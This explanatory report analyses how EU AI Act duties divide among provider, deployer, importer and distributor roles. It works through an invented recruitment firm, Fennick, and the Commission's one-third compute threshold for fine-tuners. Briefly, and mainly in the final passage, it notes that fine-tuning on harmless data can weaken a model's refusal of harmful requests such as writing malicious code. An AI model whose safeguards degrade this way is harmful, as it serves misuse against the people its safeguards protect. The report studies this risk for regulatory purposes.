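# How AI safety duties divide when one organization fine-tunes, builds on, resells and uses the same models

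## The steps from trained model to user

Most organisations that sell or use artificial intelligence did not build all of it. One company trains a general-purpose model, meaning one trained broadly enough to serve many tasks and products. Another company adjusts the model, another builds a product around it, and a bank or hospital uses the product without having helped to make it. Safety laws tend to divide duties along similar lines. The European Union's AI Act, for example, gives different duties to the "provider" that supplies a model or system under its own name, the "distributor" that passes it on, and the "deployer" that uses it at work.

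This is simple enough when each company handles one step, but many handle several. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, points out that one large technology company might train the model, build the product and use it. Whether that company then holds all the duties or some are left uncovered depends a good deal on what a firm can see and change at each step.

### An invented firm

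Take an imaginary company, Fennick, that sells recruitment software in Europe. It does five things with AI:

- (a) It downloads another company's open-weight model and fine-tunes it on CVs and past hiring decisions. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. "Open-weight" means that anyone may download, run and alter them within the terms of a licence. Fine-tuning is further training on new data to change how the model behaves.
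- (b) It sells a CV-screening tool that runs on the altered model.
- (c) It offers the altered weights to outsiders, both for download and through its own cloud service.
- (d) It resells another company's chatbot under that company's brand.
- (e) It uses the screening tool on people who apply for jobs at Fennick.

Training the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Fennick's fine-tuning took 2 × 10²¹, or about 0.07 percent as many. This ratio is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed, since a short run of training on hiring decisions can change which applicants a model prefers.

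### What each step lets a firm see and change

The company that trains a model chooses the data, runs the training and tests the result, so it knows which tests went badly. It knows much less about what people will later do with the model. Its customers know how they plan to use the model but much less about how it was made. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that firms deploying AI typically have no access to the model and often have little information about its training or testing. If a facial recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, every application that relies on it inherits the fault, and the application's developers may learn of it only when something odd happens.

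Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than the original training, so most firms can afford it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes one of the two ways to do it, hosted fine-tuning, in which a firm uploads its data to the model provider's machines, pays for the training, and then pays again to use the resulting model. The provider keeps the weights on its machines, while the customer knows its own data. Preparing the data is much of the work. The makers of CoCounsel, a legal assistant, spent six months refining a set of about 30,000 legal questions.

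Fennick, by contrast, has the weights, so it can run any test on them and retrain them as often as it wants. But Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, observe that a copy of a trained model does not inherently come with the training data. Fennick could therefore discover that its model marks down a certain kind of CV and still be unable to tell whether the original developer's data is the cause.

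The next step is wrapping, which means building a product around a model without retraining it. Fennick adds instructions, a page that ranks applicants and a link to each customer's recruitment database. The usable product is called an AI system, and whoever wraps the model decides what goes into the model and what happens to its output. Much of this control comes from the system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before the user's input. Several companies in a chain may each add one. According to *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from system prompts, each organisation can see only the prompts it added. A company that buys Fennick's chatbot and adds its own rules may therefore not know which other instructions affect the answers.

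Hosting means running the model and letting others reach it over the internet, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. A host has a lot of control because it can monitor traffic, update the model or cut a customer off. Cobbe and colleagues describe hosts that reserve such rights in take-it-or-leave-it contracts, disclaim responsibility for whatever happens through the service, and make few if any checks on who their customers are. A developer that offers its model for download gives up most of this control. Engler and Renda note that a company offering its model through an API can shut out people who misuse it, while an open-source developer cannot. Fennick hosts its model and also offers the same weights for download, so it can suspend a cloud customer who uses the model for fraud, but not someone who downloaded a copy last month.

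A reseller usually has the least access to the technology. With the chatbot, Fennick picks the customers, signs the contracts and probably hears the complaints, but it cannot inspect or repair the model. Some resellers put their own name on the product. Cobbe and colleagues mention, for example, exam-monitoring software sold to universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. Fennick keeps the maker's brand on the chatbot, so its customers know who made it.

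In the last step, the user decides what to use the system for, what to put into it and whether a person looks at the output. A manager who rejects every applicant below a certain score makes a choice that matters for safety, and the original developer will never hear of it. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that users often have a limited view of the earlier steps, whether or not they pay for the service.

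These steps happen more than once. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses that modern systems are rarely static, because companies keep updating and repurposing them. For example, a customer may test a hosted model in March and be using a different one in May.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the supply chain beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those companies deal with, but it often knows nothing about companies further away in the chain.

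Their main worry is how this affects risk assessment, on which much AI regulation depends. Assessing a risk properly requires knowing both how the technology was made and where it is in use. They argue that in many cases no single company knows enough about both, so risk management is arguably the wrong tool for these chains. They consider ways to help companies see further along the chain, such as identity checks on customers and monitoring for misuse, but expect these to add only a step or two of visibility. Their argument is conceptual and draws on how cloud AI services work. They do not measure how often firms lack the information they need.

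Fennick does not fit this argument neatly. When it screens its own applicants, it knows how it fine-tuned the model and can also watch its staff use the tool, a combination that Cobbe and colleagues find missing elsewhere. Holding several roles can therefore extend a firm's horizon, though Fennick still cannot see the original training or what downloaders do with the model. Even the knowledge it has may be split between one person in engineering who knows about the fine-tuning and one in personnel who knows how staff use the tool.

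### Seven arrangements

Engler and Renda examined the same chains from a legal perspective. In their view, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act assumed a linear chain, in which one company places a system on the market and is responsible for it. They contrasted this with seven arrangements they saw in business. The table lists these arrangements and adds where Fennick's activities would fit.

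| Arrangement | Who can inspect or change what | Fennick |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A company develops a system and uses it internally | That company, throughout | Nearest to (e), though Fennick did not train the original model |
| 2. A contractor develops a system for one client | The client controls a system that it may not fully understand | – |
| 3. A company sells access through an application or API | The seller; clients only send inputs and receive outputs | (b), and the cloud half of (c) |
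| 4. A vendor sells software that trains a model on the buyer's data | The vendor controls the code and the buyer controls the data | – |
| 5. A vendor sells a system that keeps learning in use | The vendor builds it, but the buyer's data can change how it works | – |
| 6. One developer trains a model and another fine-tunes it | The second developer can test and retrain the model directly | (a) as second developer; the download half of (c) as first |
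| 7. A developer combines several systems into one | Depends on the access that comes with each component | – |

Engler and Renda say that many businesses will engage in more than one of these types. Fennick's activities do not match the types one to one. Its cloud service and its download fall under different types although the weights are identical. Under type 6, Fennick is the second developer in relation to the company it took the model from, and the first in relation to anyone who retrains its version. The chatbot fits none of the seven types, because none describes a firm that only passes on a finished product. Fine-tuning through an API falls somewhere between types 3 and 6.

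The typology is still useful for identifying risky arrangements. Engler's plain-language version, Brookings' *A typology of the machine learning value chain*, rates types 3 and 4 as the riskiest for important decisions, because the company relying on the model can hardly examine it, and in type 4 nobody can examine it fully. It considers fine-tuning less risky, because the second developer gets the model itself and can test it. That seems right, but a developer that can test a model may not do so, and Fennick has weak commercial reasons to thoroughly check weights that it gives away.

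### How common such firms are

Nobody seems to have counted the companies that work at several steps. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest, with a large map of the industry. The researchers began with 36 major model developers and searched Google, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, for news of their partnerships and deals, which produced over 13,000 documents. They used a language model to read each document twice and record which organisations supply, invest in or own which others. The full dataset covers about 9,700 organisations, but most of the analysis uses the 4,520 that appeared at least three times and the 37,472 links among them. When the researchers checked 50 random records by hand, 45 were right on all five points checked, one was wrong on one point, and four could not be checked. This suggests that the recorded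 links are mostly accurate, but it doesn't measure how many links are missing.

The map shows a concentrated industry. The best-connected tenth of companies accounts for about 80 percent of the relationships between companies, and about 85 percent of those involving models. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links.

Several of these companies also appear at multiple steps. Cen and colleagues rank organisations by number of links within each area of the industry, and Google and OpenAI are in the top five for computing power, data, models and applications. Microsoft and NVIDIA are each in the top five for three of those four areas. The rankings count links in both directions, so OpenAI's place under computing power may reflect what it buys more than what it sells. The researchers also find that the same few companies connect otherwise separate clusters in the network,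 and they take this as a sign that these companies play multiple roles. This is weak evidence, because the clusters mostly follow geography and product lines rather than the steps of production.

The individual links are more convincing, because it is common, at least among the largest companies, to mix adapting, supplying and reselling models as Fennick does. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients need a larger one, and contributes its own specialised models for NVIDIA to distribute. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, gets OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud and supplies its own model for a car's onboard assistant. Microsoft also offers its own models for developers to tune on other companies' platforms.

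The map is less useful for smaller firms. It covers the big developers most densely and omits private contracts, and a company of Fennick's size could easily fall below its three-mention cutoff. It also treats each company as a single point. The researchers merged DeepMind and Alphabet into Google, so the map would not show a safety task that was dropped between two of Google's divisions.

### Unassigned, duplicated and split duties

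*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "accountability fragmentation" for what happens when several companies contribute to one outcome. It gives three causes. Companies don't share what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons. A company may not realise that it has created a risk. A risk may also come from the way the parts interact and show up only in use. All three can happen to Fennick, but they lead to different problems, so it helps to treat them separately.

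A duty can be left unassigned. Suppose that training on CVs made the model less likely to refuse to write malicious code. The original developer tested the model before Fennick changed it, and Fennick tested only how well its tool ranks applicants. If the law regards 0.07 percent of extra computation as too little to make Fennick responsible for the model as a whole, then nobody has to check the altered weights for dangers unrelated to hiring, even though anyone can download them.

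A duty is duplicated when two parties hold it. Suppose the screening tool begins to mark down applicants with career gaps. Both Fennick, which sells the tool, and the customer using it have to monitor it. Monitoring by both may well be better than monitoring by one, particularly because the customer sees the individual applicants and Fennick can compare customers. The danger is that each relies on the other to do it.

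A duty is split when one firm holds it but no single unit within the firm carries out all of it. Fennick runs this risk when it uses its own tool to screen its job applicants. Its engineers know that the fine-tuning data contained few people over fifty, its personnel department knows whom it turned away, and its cloud team keeps the records of every score. Because Fennick both made and uses the tool, a regulator could easily identify it as responsible for the fine-tuning and the hiring decisions. But unless someone at Fennick has the job of combining what the three teams know, the company may first learn of any age bias from a rejected applicant's lawyer.

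## Legal roles and how one firm comes to hold several

The AI Act places its safety duties on "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the EU. The Austrian regulator RTR, in *Actors*, traces these roles to older EU product law. They suit a physical product that passes from manufacturer to importer to shop to customer. Fennick's five activities don't form a chain like this, so it has to work out its role separately for each one.

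The definitions are in Article 3 of the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved several deadlines but left the four main definitions unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text with the changes marked.

### Provider, deployer, importer and distributor

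A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and then, under its own name or trademark, places the system or model on the EU market or puts the system into service. The provider can be a person, company, public authority or other body. A firm that meets these conditions is a provider even if it gives the product away. A company that hires a contractor to build a tool and sells it under its own brand is also the provider, even if it wrote none of the code.

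"Placing on the market" means supplying something in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or starting to use it oneself. Because a firm's own use counts, a firm that never sells AI can still be a provider. For example, a bank in the EU that builds its own credit-scoring tool becomes a provider once its staff start using it. Fischer (2025), in *Who is a provider within the meaning of the European AI Regulation*, thinks that the definition of a provider is mainly about IT suppliers and that Swiss banks should not, in principle, fall under it. That seems right for a bank that buys its software.

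The heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. These are mostly systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Annex III includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications", which describes Fennick's screening tool well. Before selling such a tool, the provider has to:

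- assess whether it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years
- set up a quality management system
- sign a declaration that the tool complies, attach the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database.

The provider of a recruitment tool carries out the assessment without an outside inspector. After the sale, the provider must monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents. If the tool turns out not to comply, the provider must fix, disable, withdraw or recall it.

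A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. RTR describes it as the party that decides whether and how to use the system. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and representative enough for the purpose. An employer must also tell job applicants that it is using the system on them. A deployer that has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions must stop using it and inform the authorities.

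An importer is a person or company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name or trademark of someone established outside the EU. If the system is high-risk, the importer must verify that the foreign provider has assessed and documented it, attached the CE mark and appointed a representative in the EU.

A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available in the EU. Before selling a high-risk system, it has to check for the CE mark, the declaration and the instructions. It must not sell a system it has reason to think does not comply. If it finds the problem after the sale, it must correct, withdraw or recall the system, or make sure someone else does.

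These duties of importers and distributors apply only to high-risk systems. A firm that resells an ordinary chatbot is still a distributor, but it has almost no duties in that role beyond cooperating with the authorities. The chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, and both providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI.

### Models and systems

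Only one of these four roles, the provider's, covers models as well as systems. The definitions of "provider", "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" all include "a general-purpose AI model", while those of deployer, importer and distributor mention only "an AI system". The difference is unlikely to be a mistake, because the definition of the EU representative of a foreign provider also mentions both models and systems. A company that passes on someone else's model therefore makes it available on the market, but the Act has no name for such a company. This gap matters most to firms that host or republish models.

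"Putting into service" also applies only to systems. According to Fischer, this is because the Act treats a model as merely a preliminary stage of a system.

The provider of a general-purpose model has a different set of duties from the provider of a high-risk system. It must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to the companies that build systems on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
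- publish a summary of the training content.

A provider that releases the weights under a free and open licence and publishes information about the model's architecture and use is exempt from the first two. Providers of models with "systemic risk" never get this exemption, and they must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model that Fennick downloaded took 3 × 10²⁴, about 30% of that.

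A company can be both kinds of provider. Under the Act, a "downstream provider" is the provider of a system that includes a model, whether the model is its own or another company's. A developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model is thus the provider of the model and the downstream provider of the chatbot. Its duty to inform companies that build on its model then includes informing itself, so in practice one team has to pass documents to another. Fennick is the downstream provider of its screening tool regardless of how much it changed the model.

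### One role for each system

A firm's role depends on the particular system or model it is dealing with. The provider of one product may be the deployer of another and have no role for a third. The clearest evidence is in Article 25, which makes a firm the provider of someone else's high-risk system if, for example, the firm substantially modifies that system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, the original supplier then stops being the provider "of that specific AI system". It remains the provider of everything else it sells, presumably including unmodified copies of the same product.

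A company's role can also change. In *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the law firm Steptoe advises companies to review their classification regularly, because it depends on what they do with the system.

Some firms hold several roles because they do different things with different products. Fennick, for example, sells a screening tool and resells a chatbot. These two roles hardly affect each other, and Fennick could hand the chatbot business to a separate company without changing anything about the tool.

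Most of the complications arise when a firm does several things with the same product. Fennick both supplies and uses the screening tool, so it is the provider and the deployer of one system. The definition of a deployer does not exclude the provider. Shoosmiths, in *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain*, gives a similar example of an organisation that modifies a system and then uses it. The bank that builds a credit-scoring tool for its own staff also holds both roles, though it may not think of itself as supplying anything.

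### Recital 83

The Act deals with such firms in Recital 83. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not create duties of their own. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 83*, operators with more than one role at the same time "should therefore fulfil cumulatively all relevant obligations associated with those roles". So however well Fennick tested the tool as a provider before selling it, it still has duties as a deployer, such as putting someone competent in charge of overseeing the tool when its own personnel department uses it.

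The recital's example, a firm that acts as importer and distributor at the same time, is less helpful because Article 3 defines a distributor as someone "other than the provider or the importer".

The example makes sense if the firm imports one system and distributes another, since the exclusion then has no effect. RTR goes further and considers that the two roles may coincide when an importer buys a system from the provider and makes it available at the same time, which seems to describe a single system. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, because the firm becomes an importer by being the first to supply the system in the EU, and a system's importer cannot also be its distributor. If the recital and the article conflict, the article should prevail.

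The choice of reading has some practical effect, mainly after a sale, since importers and distributors make broadly similar checks before one. A distributor that finds a high-risk system it has sold does not comply must have it corrected, withdrawn or recalled. Article 23, on importers, contains no matching duty, but it requires them to inform the provider and the authorities of a risk and to cooperate with any action the authorities take. If an importer learns a month after selling a system that its accuracy falls short of the Act's requirements, on RTR's reading it must act at once, because it is also a distributor. On the stricter reading, it may be able to leave the correction to the foreign provider. The Commission's list of guidelines, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes guidance on responsibilities along the value chain, which would be a sensible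 place to settle this.

Excluding the provider causes less trouble. Without that exclusion, Fennick would have to check its own tool for a CE mark each time it sold a copy.

### When the duties start

The Act applies in stages, and the 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The main dates are now:

- **2 February 2025:** the definitions, the duty to support staff's understanding of AI, and the original list of banned practices.
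- **2 August 2025:** the duties of providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.
- **2 August 2026:** most of the remaining rules, including those on chatbots and AI-generated content. The Commission can also enforce the rules on general-purpose models and fine their providers from this date.
- **2 December 2026:** new bans on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or of children. Providers of older systems that generate content must also start marking their output as artificial.
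- **2 December 2027:** the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including recruitment.
- **2 August 2028:** the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products.

The original dates for the last two were August 2026 and August 2027. They were delayed partly because the technical standards, which would set out in detail how providers can comply, were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

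Fennick may have longer than these dates suggest, because under Article 111 a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. If Fennick started selling its tool in 2026, Fennick and its customers could remain exempt from the high-risk rules after December 2027. The exemption probably won't last long for a product that its maker keeps retraining, but it gives Fennick a reason to put off improvements.

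The start date for monitoring and incident reporting is less clear, but the more sensible reading is that these duties also start in December 2027 for Fennick. The EU postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and the provider's duties to monitor a high-risk system and report serious incidents are in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading they have applied since August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed sections.

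### Fennick's roles

The table applies all this to Fennick, assuming that Fennick and the chatbot's maker are both in the EU, that the chatbot is not high-risk, and that the screening tool is not exempt as an older system. An asterisk marks a duty that both the provider and the deployer of the screening tool hold.

| Activity | Role | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fine-tunes an open-weight model | None for the fine-tuning itself | None | – |
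| (b) Sells the CV-screening tool | Provider of a high-risk system | Assessment, documentation, CE mark, registration; logs\*, monitoring\*, incident reports\* | 2 December 2027 |
| (c) Offers the altered weights for download and through its cloud service | Probably none | A written agreement with any customer that builds a high-risk system on the model | 2 December 2027 |
| (d) Resells another company's chatbot | Distributor | Almost none | – |
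| (e) Uses the screening tool on its own applicants | Deployer of a high-risk system, as well as its provider | Following the instructions, human oversight, telling applicants; logs\*, monitoring\*, incident reports\* | 2 December 2027 |

As a provider and deployer, Fennick has also had to support its staff's understanding of AI since February 2025, or since it started these activities if that was later.

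Fine-tuning alone gives Fennick no legal role because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. When Fennick supplies the altered weights to others in activity (c), whether it becomes the provider of the altered model depends on a compute threshold. Its fine-tuning used 0.07 percent of the original training compute, far below that threshold. If Fennick did count as the provider, the duties for general-purpose models would already apply, and the Commission could already enforce them.

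If Fennick isn't the provider, no other role fits. It can't be the distributor of the weights, because only systems have distributors. This is a strange result, because Fennick has far more control over the weights than over the chatbot, yet it has a legal role for the chatbot and probably none for the weights. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps how firms move from one role to another and concludes that the rules, particularly Article 25, make accountability follow control. That is a fair description of the rules for high-risk systems, but it doesn't fit activity (c).

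In the chatbot's row, Fennick would change from distributor to importer if the maker were American and Fennick were the first to supply the chatbot in the EU. If the American company already sold it online to European customers, that company would have placed it on the market itself and Fennick would remain a distributor. The difference is small for an ordinary chatbot, but for a high-risk system Fennick would need to know which company had supplied it in the EU first.

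### Duties that double

Keeping logs is the simplest of the three duties that the provider and the deployer each have. Each must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. When Fennick uses its own tool, one set of logs should satisfy both duties. When a customer uses the tool on Fennick's servers, Fennick probably controls most of the logs, so the customer may have few to keep.

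Monitoring, by contrast, involves two separate tasks. A deployer watches the system in its own workplace, following the provider's instructions. A provider has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. Fennick can't meet one duty by carrying out the other, because a fault that is obvious across forty customers may not show up among its own applicants. A deployer must also pass relevant information to the provider, but Fennick is both. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, gives no guidance on who in such a firm should tell whom.

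Incident reporting has the strictest deadlines. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the incident, and always within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights is also a "serious incident", so unlawful age discrimination by a screening tool could well count.

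The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If one firm is both, the deadline can start running before its engineers know about the incident. Suppose Fennick's personnel department discovers on 1 March 2028 that the tool has been unlawfully rejecting older applicants, and the engineers hear about it on 12 March. The provider's deadline would be 16 March, so the engineers would have four days to investigate. Fennick would also have broken its duty as a deployer if the personnel department had not informed the authorities straight away.

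A company that trains a model with systemic risk has a third reporting duty. It must report serious incidents involving the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the company also builds a high-risk system on the model and uses that system, one incident can require it to report as the model's developer, the system's provider and the system's user. The 2026 amendment simplifies this by making the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the model. Providers of these systems report to the AI Office instead of to national authorities.

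Fennick does not benefit from this, because another company trained its model. Fennick must report to the authority of each country where an incident occurs, so one fault that causes unlawful rejections in six countries could require reports to six authorities.

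## When fine-tuning makes a firm the model's provider

The AI Act does not specify when a firm that fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the altered version. The European Commission, which enforces the rules on these models, addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Under the guidelines, a "downstream modifier" becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

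The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### The one-third threshold

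For Fennick's model, which took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁴. Fennick's 2 × 10²¹ is one five-hundredth of that.

A firm can estimate its computation by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One of the Commission's examples uses NVIDIA's H100 chip, running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, eight chips would finish Fennick's fine-tuning in about six days but would take about eight years to reach the threshold.

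For some common types of language model, there is a simpler estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If Fennick's model has 50 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, C is 3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning normally leaves the model's size about the same, so one-third of the original compute corresponds to roughly one-third of the original data. Fennick would have to train on about 3.3 trillion tokens of CVs and hiring decisions to cross the threshold, and it used fewer than 7 billion.

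The Commission chose a ratio to treat large and small models alike. Training on the same data takes more computation in a larger model, so a fixed threshold would cover modest changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The Commission also expects a modification of this size to involve a lot of new data and, in a model with systemic risk, to create dangers that the original developer could not reasonably foresee.

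The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large now, but it expects more in future. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* mentions an estimate that the training after the first large run may have accounted for 40 percent of the computation for OpenAI's o1 model. That would be two-thirds as much as all the computation before it, so if another company had done the later training, it would have used twice the one-third threshold.

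*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission does not explain whether a series of smaller changes should be added together, and advises modifiers to keep a running total. If one firm adds 20 percent and passes the model to a second firm, which adds another 20 percent, perhaps neither becomes a provider.

An earlier draft of the guidelines would have addressed one version of this problem by also making a modifier a provider if its training took the model's total past 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg approved, because the rule would stop firms from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing development among themselves. The final guidelines omit this rule, so a firm could add 2 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, and still stay below the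 one-third threshold of 3 × 10²⁴.

### When the original computation is unknown

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original training took, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The Commission normally regards a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training computation exceeds 10²³.

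| What the modifier knows | Threshold | Fennick's 2 × 10²¹ as a share |
|---|---|---|
| The original training took 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 0.2% |
| Original computation unknown, no systemic risk | about 3.3 × 10²² | 6% |
| Original computation unknown, systemic risk | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.06% |

If Fennick did not know how much compute the original training used, its threshold would fall by a factor of 30, but Fennick would still be below it. A firm that used 5 × 10²² operations to fine-tune the same model would become a provider if it did not know the figure, even though it would be far below the threshold otherwise. Not knowing the figure will hardly ever help a modifier, because the substitute threshold is a third of the lowest amount of compute that the original training could normally have used.

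This seems harsh on modifiers, since the original developer has the computation figure, but it gives modifiers a good reason to ask for it, and many will be able to estimate it. The Commission estimated the computation behind eight small models, in most cases from their parameter and token counts.

### What a modifier must do once it is a provider

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The firm must document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of those data. If it is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. Fennick would have to describe its CVs and hiring decisions but not the data used to train the original model. An open-source exemption could reduce Fennick's duties further.

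The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the altered model does too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the other systemic-risk duties, such as testing the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Commission does not limit these duties to the modification, which makes sense because nobody can test a modification separately from the model. Few firms will have these duties, because they normally apply only when the modification uses at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than it took to train the model that Fennick downloaded.

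### The original developer's own fine-tuning

The one-third threshold applies only to firms that modify someone else's model. When the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the Commission always treats the result as the same model, however much computation the developer uses. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, reports that under the draft, a developer's own modifications could also create a new model.

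The original developer does not escape its duties this way, because it is already the provider. It must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. This is stricter in one respect than the rule for modifiers, since even a small change can require an update. Suppose Fennick had also trained its own general-purpose model, and ran the same six days of fine-tuning on both that model and the downloaded one. It would have to update the documentation for its own model but would probably have no such duty for the other. A firm that both trains models and adapts other companies' models therefore needs to keep track of where each one came from.

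The rule does favour original developers on timing. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that deadline to such a model throughout its life. A developer that released a model in June 2025 and retrained it in 2026, using half as much computation as the original training, could still rely on the 2027 deadline. If another firm did the same retraining and released the result, it would be the provider of a new model and would have to comply immediately.

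Hosted fine-tuning is harder to classify because the customer supplies the data and the developer runs the training. The Commission would decide case by case who had modified the model, and it suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. That factor points to the developer, which may then have to answer for training on data it has barely examined.

### Releasing a lightly altered model under one's own name

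When the modifier is below the threshold, Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible for the altered model, even for changes it did not make. But the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed, so the documentation may never be updated. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to require reports of changes, rights of audit and compensation for any fines. This could work for paying customers of a hosted model, but it would not work well for Fennick's model, which anyone can download. A developer that added such terms to an open licence could also lose its exemption. Hacker and Holweg reject holding the original provider responsible for others' changes, because it often won't know that the fine-tuning took place.

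Orrick makes an exception for a modifier that puts the altered model on the market under its own name. It bases this on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, which it reads as making that modifier the provider. The exception would cover Fennick if it published its altered weights as, say, "Fennick-Recruit".

The Act gives this view some support, because its definition of a provider sets no minimum amount of development. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) combines this definition with Recital 97, which mentions fine-tuning models into new ones, and concludes that a firm that markets a modified model may become its provider. It also notes that the Act is too vague about what counts as a model to settle the question.

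Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by analogy. A firm that puts its name on someone else's high-risk system becomes that system's provider, and they would apply the same rule to general-purpose models because in both cases the firm uses the trust people place in its name. In their example, a company that gives its staff a tool called "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes the model's provider, but it could avoid this by choosing a name like "UnicornGPT".

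The European Commission suggests otherwise in its published answers to common questions. It says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third as much computation as the original training, and it mentions no exception for a firm that uses its own name. Another law firm, CMS, gives the example in *General-purpose AI models* of a company that modestly fine-tunes a model and sells a chatbot built on it under its own brand. CMS considers this company the provider of the chatbot but not of the model. This example doesn't settle Fennick's case, because Fennick would be putting its name on the model itself.

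Whether Fennick is a provider depends largely on whether its lightly altered model, Fennick-Recruit, counts as a new model, because only the first supply of a model counts as placing it on the market. If the model is new, Fennick is the first to supply it and so fits the definition of a provider. If it is still the original model, another company supplied it first and Fennick has only changed the name. Fennick is probably not the provider, because the Commission's guidelines support the second reading and the Commission would bring any case. The analogy with high-risk systems seems weak, because the EU's legislators wrote a renaming rule for those systems but not for models. A court could still disagree, and Fennick could protect itself with fairly little effort by documenting its fine-tuning.

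### How fine-tuning affects refusals

A compute threshold is a good guide to safety only if a small amount of training changes a model's safety only slightly. There has been evidence against this since at least 2023, when Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) summarises. A firm that fine-tunes a chat model for an ordinary purpose can therefore accidentally undo some of its training to refuse harmful requests.

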